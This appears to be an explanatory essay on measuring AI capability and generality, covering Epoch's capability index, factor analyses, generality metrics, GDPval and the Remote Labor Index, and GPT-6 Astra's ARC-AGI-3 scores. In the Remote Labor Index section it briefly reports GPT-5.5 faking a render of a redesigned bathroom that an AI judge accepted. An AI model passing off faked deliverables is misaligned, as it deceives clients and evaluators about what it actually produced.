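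The difficulties aren't known in advance, but they can be estimated by comparing the scores of models that took the same benchmarks. With slopes of 0.1, a model's scores of 88% on one benchmark and 50% on another suggest that the second is about 20 points harder. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

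Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The last row below applies the same formula to GPT-6 Astra's index value.

| Index value | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
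| 167 | 85% | 99% |

ARC-AGI distinguishes sharply between models whose capability is near its difficulty, but hardly at all between two very strong models. WeirdML distinguishes less sharply than ARC-AGI but over a wider range of capability.

Classical item response theory uses right and wrong answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because developers often don't publish results for single questions. This reintroduces a kind of weighting. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would make it count about twice as much, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

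### What a value of 150 means

The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* listed Claude Opus 5 at 159 and Claude Fable 5 at 161. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so GPT-6 Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 represents a little more than a year's progress.

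GPT-5 mini, at a medium reasoning setting, has an index value of about 142, which is not a percentage. In Epoch AI's data, it scored 78% on a practice version of the AIME mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. The method attributes most of that gap to the difference in difficulty between the tests rather than to unevenness in the model's abilities.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the EA Forum, disputes this. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because modeling assumptions fix the intervals. A check by Ho and colleagues gives the objection some support. They replaced the logistic curve with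 a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about equally well. If the data cannot determine which curve is right, the exact distances between models are also uncertain. The order of two models that are far apart is more reliable than the size of the gap between them.

The scale also has no point that corresponds to an average adult or an expert, so an index value cannot be converted into one of DeepMind's levels. Adding people to the scale would be awkward because a single order of difficulty can't fit both people and many of the models. People generally do much better on simple visual puzzles than on graduate-level science questions, and many models show the opposite pattern.

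### What one number assumes

Every benchmark has a positive slope, so the formula implies that the more capable of two models should have the higher expected score on all of them. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" does not capture a model's abilities cleanly, and that they used one for simplicity.

It still predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on average. Some of the misses follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Google's Gemini models did better.

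Ho and colleagues also tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters. They dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times, and the estimated rate of progress hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 in the full data. (One unit on their original scale is roughly 25 points on the published index.) They then compared benchmarks on which major AI companies had reported results with benchmarks the companies had ignored. Models looked 0.12 units better on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

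Epoch now publishes separate values for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software values use only the relevant benchmarks from the general index, while the cybersecurity value adds 34 others. Claude Opus 5 has a value of 159 overall and 161 for software, where it ties with Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude also did better on software than overall. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics value was within a point of the general one.

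Differences this small make the models look very even, because of how the index measures difficulty. Epoch notes that difficulty reflects how hard tasks are for AI systems on average, not for people. If every model fails to count the mugs in a photograph, the fit will give mug-counting a high difficulty, and no model will look weak for failing at it. The index can therefore show that Claude is better at software than other models with the same overall value, but it can't show that AI models as a group are bad at something most people find easy.

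The single number also hides unevenness in an individual model. If four benchmarks have the same difficulty of 145, the same slope, and the same amount of noise, a model that scores 50% on all four has a best-fitting ability of 145. So does a model that scores 85% on two and 15% on the other two. Under Epoch's current formulas, with the benchmarks' values held fixed, both models also have the same margin of error, so it doesn't reveal the unevenness either.

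### Does one ability explain the scores?

The index would be a better guide to untested tasks if all the scores depended on a single ability, as many psychologists believe people's test scores do. Researchers have looked for such an ability with factor analysis, treating each AI model as a test-taker.

The early results differed. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) covered 29 models and 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analyzed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor and a smaller one for knowledge, reading and writing. Also in 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto argued that a handful of components explain much of the variation in benchmark scores. Within some model families, these components rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in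 training.

More recent data point to one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of *g* in people. Every benchmark's correlation with the factor, called its loading, was above 0.76. The study cautiously concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing and that testers need others.

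Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The first component explained about half the variance and gave every listed benchmark a positive weight. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at using computers and completing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

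The analysis covered benchmarks from 2023 onward and models with at least eight scores. Many scores were still missing, so Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases. These estimates could make the data look more orderly than they are.

Two explanations fit a large first component. In what the essay calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it improves the whole model. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The essay treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

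The difference matters greatly for placement because a high index value is a good reason to expect success on an untested task in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is a good reason only if developers have worked on that kind of task. The essay suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on still follow the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

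### Why a strong common factor allows uneven models

A common factor can come from the choice of test-takers. If psychologists gave the same tests to children aged 3 to 15, nearly all the scores would rise together because older children are better at almost everything, so the common factor would mostly reflect age. AI models differ in a similar way in their size, training and release date. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover only recent models may agree less.

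*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes a stronger version of this criticism, arguing that ordinary factor models, and scaling laws like those of Ruan and colleagues, wrongly treat a model's scale as a capability. Its alternative separates the two. It fitted the scores better for its complexity than the factor models did, and predicted new results better than the scaling laws.

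Even a perfect common factor would not make any single model even. The invented models below have taken three tests, and the scores are percentiles among adults:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| Medium | 80 | 65 | 5 |
| Large | 99 | 90 | 8 |

The larger model does better on every test, every pair of tests correlates at more than 0.99, and one factor explains nearly all the variation. Yet the larger model scores at the 99th percentile in mathematics and the 8th on visual puzzles.

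Factor analysis misses this because it works from correlations, which ignore each test's average. The correlations reflect the large model's lead over the other two at visual puzzles, but not the fact that all three are terrible at them by human standards. Finding a single factor therefore shows that models differ mainly along one dimension, and a model can have a high value on both that factor and Morris and colleagues' jaggedness index.

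### Universal intelligence and its weights

Factor studies need a population of test-takers, so they cannot say how general a single system would be if it were the only one. Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a definition without that limitation in 2007, long before Legg worked on the Levels of AGI. Their universal intelligence is an agent's expected success across all computable environments, meaning every situation that a computer program could simulate:

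Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The sum runs over all environments, and each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

The definition covers breadth and performance in one formula, without referring to people or any particular list of tasks. But no procedure can calculate K for every environment, so the formula can guide the design of tests but cannot be used as a test itself. The weights also depend on the programming language in which the programs are written. Suppose the shortest program for game X takes 10 bits and the one for game Y takes 12. X then counts four times as much as Y, so a system that wins only at X scores higher than one that wins only at Y. In a language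 where the lengths are reversed, the system that wins only at Y scores higher. Legg and Hutter's definition therefore still depends on a choice, though choosing a language is more principled than choosing tasks.

Their measure is also a weighted average, so enormous success in some environments can make up for failure in others.

### Separating capability from generality

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure capability and generality as separate numbers. They argue that no agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so generality has to mean comprehensive performance up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, a young child who can do the easy tasks of every kind is quite general but not very capable, while a chess program is capable but not general. Neither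 number depends on a population, so both can describe a single system.

The calculation starts from a curve, ψ(h), which gives the share of tasks at difficulty h that the system gets right. Capability is the area under the curve. Generality is high when the curve stays near 100% and then drops steeply, and low when successes and failures are mixed over a wide range of difficulty. In symbols:

Capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

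Spread: S = √(2 ∫ h·ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality: Γ = 1 / S

For a curve that only falls, the spread is the standard deviation of the difficulty at which the system begins to fail. Two invented systems illustrate this, with tasks split equally between two fields and difficulty ranging from 0 to 10.

| | Field 1: succeeds up to | Field 2: succeeds up to | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
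| System A | 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| System B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

System A solves every task up to difficulty 4, half of those between 4 and 6, and none above 6. System B solves half the tasks at every difficulty, because it can do everything in one field and nothing in the other. Both systems have an average capability of 5, but A's generality is five times B's. Reporting generality alongside capability also preserves information about the weaker field. In this simple case, capability minus spread equals the system's level in that field, which is 4 for A and 0 for B.

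The difficult part is deciding how hard each task is. A model might solve olympiad problems but often misread a clock. If difficulty means difficulty for people, the model fails easy tasks and passes hard ones, so its generality is low. If difficulty is calculated from AI models' results, as in Epoch's index, reading a clock becomes a hard task and the same model looks more general. A measure of one system's generality can therefore still depend on a population of people or AI models through its difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure needs a scale based on the tasks themselves.

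Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, observes that benchmarks with more and more tasks are supposed to reward general systems, but the best-performing methods may not be the most general. He compares this to Spearman's law, under which people's scores on different tests correlate less strongly at higher levels of ability. If AI systems behaved the same way, the systems at the top of a leaderboard would be the hardest to describe with one number.

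### Rating what each task demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, try to build such scales. Before looking at which AI systems pass the tasks, they rate the tasks using 18 rubrics, which are written descriptions of each level of demand. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the method to pick small sets of informative test questions, lists dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowledge of the natural sciences. The language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each dimension.

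A question about which train gets a passenger with a bicycle to a meeting on time might be rated 3 for finding the relevant information in a long timetable, 2 for quantitative reasoning and 0 for natural science. A system's results on many rated questions then show what level of each demand it can handle. A system that can handle level 4 in quantitative reasoning but only level 2 in finding relevant information will probably fail this question, because the timetable search requires level 3. An average score on a travel-planning benchmark would not explain that failure.

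Zhou and colleagues also train an assessor, a separate program that predicts whether a given system will answer a given question correctly. It uses the demand levels and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. They report high predictive power for unseen questions, including questions from tasks and benchmarks that were not in the assessor's training data. Predicting success on single questions is harder than predicting average benchmark scores, which is what Epoch's index does.

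The resulting ability levels do not depend on which other models or people took the test, so they can reveal a weakness that all models share. This is an advantage over the index for judging jaggedness. But the rubrics describe what a task seems to require when people analyze it. A model may answer a spatial question by recalling a similar text, which would make its spatial level misleading. Accurate predictions on new kinds of question are the best available evidence against this problem, though they don't rule it out. The ratings also come from GPT-4o, so any systematic error in its judgment of what makes a question hard could affect every system's profile.

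Getting a single level from these scales still requires combining 18 abilities. But a firm could use the scales to rate the tasks in a particular job and compare those ratings with a system's abilities, which would avoid the need for a universal aggregation rule. A low level in natural science would then count against the system only if the job required it.

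## Two tests of paid work compared: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Testers can check whether a system can do a job by giving it the work and judging the results, which is more direct than comparing its abilities with the job's demands. This approach suits definitions such as OpenAI's, under which AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work, because the tasks come from the economy instead of a theory of the mind.

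In autumn 2025, researchers published two tests built on this idea, with very different results. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model came close to matching experienced professionals. On the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (a company that tests AI models and supplies training data), the best system completed 2.5% of the projects.

### How each battery works

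*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses national statistics to choose which occupations to test. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each, it looks for the five occupations with the largest total wages, counting only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. This gave 44 occupations, from registered nurses to concierges, which together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation.

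In a GDPval task, the system receives a request, often with reference files, and must produce the finished work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives the example of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer who has to prepare a price quote in Excel.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the Remote Labor Index from finished jobs. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240. Each project has a brief, input files and the version a professional made. One project was to produce five animations showing off a pair of earbuds, along with the 3D models.

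| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Graders | Experts in the same occupation, who are not told which work is AI-made | Trained evaluators, three per project |
| What counts as success | Graders prefer the AI's work to the professional's, or call it a tie | The work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
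| Best result at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus, an AI agent) |
| GPT-5 at launch | 39.0% | 1.7% |

(It isn't clear whether GPT-5's 39.0% includes ties, because Patwardhan and colleagues define that figure as the share of wins.)

GDPval's graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they graded it, compared with about 11 minutes per evaluation on the Remote Labor Index, where many failures were obvious. Two graders agreed 71% of the time on GDPval and 94.4% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The 94.4% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

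The Remote Labor Index reports a better check, in which two of its authors regraded 50 random cases and found no work that the evaluators had wrongly failed. But a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the benchmark's launch.

### Scores in 2026

By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval, with 60% wins and 14% ties. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was still only about 4%. It then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026) reported 16.1% in July, an earlier figure that covered only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.)

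Part of that rise may come from a better harness. At launch, agents running on Scale AI's computer-use software had one hour per project by default. The newer models had up to 24 hours, access to more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found that this critic improved results.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a version of GDPval that covers newer models. It uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses between pairs into points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. A newer model does not always do better. On the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol,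 and noted that Astra took about half as many turns per task.

These ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how often a model matches a professional. Brand and Burnham add that the version they examined used an AI judge, which can be risky. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index, the judge ranked the models well but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model, which was crude and untextured.

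### Why the same model gets 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Several differences between the two tests could explain the gap, but some of the obvious ones explain little of it.

Length is one of these. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and models do worse on its longer ones. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that models' success does not fall as projects take people longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can make in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. APEX-Agents, a third test of professional work, has tasks that take experts only about two hours, yet its top score in February was 30%. It uses deliberately hard tasks and surrounds them with irrelevant files.

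Missing context doesn't explain the gap either, because both tests supply everything the system needs. Supplying it probably makes both scores too high as estimates of performance on ordinary work, where finding out what the client wants is part of the job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length.

GDPval's grading is stricter than the Remote Labor Index's in one respect, because work that is usable but slightly worse than the professional's loses on GDPval but could pass on the Remote Labor Index. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. If GDPval's graders had judged only whether the work was usable, GPT-5 might have scored around 80% instead of 39%.

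The more important difference is how each test treats a flaw. A GDPval grader can let an attractive layout make up for a small mistake, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. On the Remote Labor Index, one critical flaw fails the whole project, which amounts to a floor rule inside each project. An agent with an independent 60% chance of getting each of five animations right would get all five right only about 8% of the time.

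The kind of work is probably the largest cause of the gap between the two results. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index excluded Upwork's content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so it overrepresents work that AI does badly. The early agents succeeded at some sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts. Their failures included 8-second videos where the client wanted 8 minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%.

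Neither score is therefore an estimate of the share of all digital work that AI can do. A test that mixed the two kinds of task would give a result between these scores, depending on the proportion of each.

### What counts as "most" of the work?

If "most" means more than half, GPT-5.2 Pro met the requirement on GDPval in February, while Claude Fable 5 was far below it on the Remote Labor Index months later. The result also depends on whether ties count. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won 50% of its GDPval comparisons with professionals and tied 21%, so it matched or outperformed them in 71% of comparisons but outperformed them in only half.

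The answer also depends on the weight given to each task. GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, although general and operations managers together earn $477 billion a year and concierges earn $1.8 billion. The distribution of task lengths and wages in Patwardhan and colleagues' paper shows how much the weighting could matter. The two systems below are invented.

| What the system can do on GDPval | Share by number of tasks | Share by another weight |
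|---|---|---|
| The shortest three-quarters of the tasks, up to 10 hours each | 75% | At most 46% of hours |
| Every task except those in the seven occupations with the largest total wages | 84% | 47% of wages |

Both systems can do most of the work when it is measured by number of tasks, but not by the other measure. The seven occupations in the second row include managers, nurses, software developers and lawyers. Real models also do better on GDPval's shorter tasks, so weighting by hours would probably lower their scores.

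On the Remote Labor Index, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at launch but earned only $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4 but earned more, $1,180 against $858. Each had only four or five successes, so a single well-paid job can reverse their order. Weighting by hours should matter less here, since success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Weighting by the number of jobs on Upwork might raise the scores, because software makes up a larger share of the jobs there than of the index's projects.

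Weighting work by wages seems natural for a definition about economic value, but a system could then fall below "most" because of its own success. If AI makes a kind of work very cheap, people earn less from it, and it counts for less in the total. Fixing the weights at a certain date would prevent this, but the battery would slowly stop representing the economy. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, already finds that demand for freelance work is shifting and that clients want new combinations of skills.

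### Work that is missing from both

GDPval excludes physical work, tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, and tasks that require talking to other people or using a company's own software. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork, contact with clients, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. One of its projects is to produce three designs for a bathroom. Neither test would include hiring and supervising the decorator, which was Todd's example of something current models can't do.

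Such work is missing for practical reasons. A fair test gives every system the same starting materials and lets a grader judge the result within an hour or two. In a six-month project, later work depends on what colleagues said earlier, and they would respond differently to each system. Much of the material would be confidential. It would also be hard to separate the system's contribution from its colleagues'.

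These omissions are systematic, because the work that is easiest to turn into a test is work that someone can describe completely and hand over, which is also the easiest to give to an AI system. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample, with more than 6,000 tasks and over 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. But its tasks were also limited to those that involve text and that a language model could attempt, so the larger sample doesn't cover the omitted work.

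### Are jobs more than lists of tasks?

A system could complete every task in both tests and still be unable to hold any of the jobs, because employees also decide what needs doing, notice when a request makes no sense, and take responsibility for the result. Brand and Burnham expect even systems with very high scores to change jobs rather than replace them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

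In GDPval's data, GPT-5 finished tasks 90 times as fast as the professionals. But if an expert reviews each result and redoes the ones that fall short, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. Each review takes 109 minutes, and the expert still has to do 61% of the tasks, which take almost seven hours each. This estimate leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes.

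Supporters of these tests can reply that a definition needs something measurable. Scale AI chose freelance projects because each comes with a clear brief, price and deliverable. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that waiting for AI to affect employment or GDP could take years or even decades, since companies adopt new technology slowly. An AI system might be able to do most jobs long before companies used it for them.

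This is a good reason to run the tests, but a score on 220 office tasks doesn't measure "most economically valuable work". A definition could specify a set of tests, their weights and a pass mark, so that people could check whether a system met it. Whoever writes that definition should state that it is narrower than OpenAI's.

Mazeika and colleagues argue, more ambitiously, that success on the tasks is evidence of general skills. A calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it couldn't do the jobs they took next. An AI system that could do all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for the test, would probably have the skills to learn new jobs as they appeared. That seems plausible for a system that scores near 100% on a very broad set of tasks. The argument is much weaker for a system that passes 51%, because it may have mastered one kind of work and none of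 the others.

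## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and other proposed tests of general intelligence

Mazeika and colleagues treat success at many kinds of paid work as indirect evidence that a system could learn new work. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure that ability directly. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, released the first version in 2019 alongside the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version, depending on the software around the model.

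### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by writing the necessary rules into a program, as early chess programmers did, or by training it on millions of examples. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000. Most of us would call the first the better learner, although a test of their skill would show no difference.

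His paper contains a formal definition, which in simplified form is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what a system has built in, and experience is what it has encountered in training or practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. Chollet defined these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence can't be calculated exactly either.

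A practical test can still follow the idea by using unfamiliar tasks, so that experience helps little. The tasks should also require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist and can block one another. If people find the tasks easy, a lack of specialist training cannot explain a system's failure.

Testing how efficiently a system learns new skills deals with uneven abilities differently from averaging its scores. A system that learned as efficiently as people do could fill its own gaps, so its current strengths and weaknesses would matter less. This approach works only if efficient learning on puzzles carries over to learning other things.

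### Three versions in seven years

| Version | Released | Format | Typical time for a person | Best AI results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find the rule that turns one colored grid into another | 30 seconds | About 20% in a 2020 contest; 53.5% in the 2024 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with several rules to combine | 5 minutes | 24% in the 2025 contest; 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 |
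| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Small video games without instructions | 7.4 minutes | 0.5% at launch; 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the third version, gives the contest figures for the first two. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and the contests. ARC Prize also reported the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 and noted that the model cost $2.20 per task, compared with $0.20 for the winning contest entry.

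The first version of ARC-AGI remained hard for AI systems for about five years. Models that answered without first working through the problem did badly, however large they became. Reasoning models did much better, and in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

ARC Prize suspects that part of the later progress came from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. The hidden test puzzles then become familiar to the model, even if nobody has leaked them. As evidence, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta while solving a puzzle. This matches the color code of the ARC puzzles, but the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the test.

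The model had almost certainly trained on ARC material. The effect on its score is less clear, because practice puzzles with the same color code had been public for years, and a model could learn the code without learning to solve any puzzles.

### Playing a game with no instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a game on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in 16 colors. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player does. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and a player has to discover what the guards do by running into them.

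Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games for demonstration, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 that ARC Prize keeps for its contest.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it gets 25% for the level, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than people, so one lucky trick can't raise the average much. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. The total is the unweighted average of all the game scores.

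The squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5%. A system could get that score by finishing the tutorial level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as people, and then getting stuck. It could also get 0.5% by playing one game in 200 perfectly and scoring zero on the rest, if there were that many games.

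ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this figure describes people as a group, and an individual could fail many of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it. At least six people finished many of the games, but the set could still include a game that eight out of ten failed.

The baseline for actions is roughly the median among people who completed a level. Because it excludes those who gave up, it is a harder standard than the average tester would set, and beating it is a stronger result than the phrase "median human" suggests.

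### Two scores for the same model

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results on the 55 semi-private games. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
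| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. If it works out that red blocks are doors but doesn't write this down, it has to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's memory-management features. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and, when the record gets too long, compresses the record instead of dropping it.

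The headline figures come from different effort settings, but there is still a large gap at the same setting. At "high", Astra scores 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. A full run cost roughly $17,000 to $23,500 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 with the Standard harness.

Keeping a fuller record of the game is a more likely main cause of the gain than preserving reasoning. With effort set to "none", there should be little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raises the score by 61.5 points. Record-keeping might also explain why Astra does better at "none" than at "low" with the Standard harness, since a model that cannot reason privately may do more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. This second explanation is a guess, and nobody has published a test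 of it.

ARC Prize uses the Standard figure to compare models from different companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that interface. The adapter figure shows how well a model does with the tools its own developer built for it.

Many early reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

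A comparison with people is less clear. A person playing one of these games remembers the last ten moves without taking notes, so the Standard harness imposes a handicap that no human tester had. On that view, 99.9% is the fairer figure, which fits Burnell and colleagues' preference for testing whole systems. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary software that rivals can't use. But ARC Prize presents it as a general category, in which each company's model would use that company's own features.

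In March, the foundation had ruled out any harness for official scores. It had reason to be wary, because a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains some of its designers' ideas about how to play. The Provider Adapter seems different in kind, because memory management helps with any long task and includes no strategy for these games.

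A third setup, called PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run code. In the maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize doesn't compare these results with those of people, who had no such tools.

### Why a near-perfect score is not proof

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could solve. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

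He was careful to write "on the benchmark". When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September. The games are small and closed. The same action in the same position always has the same effect, and every level has a definite end, but real work often has neither property.

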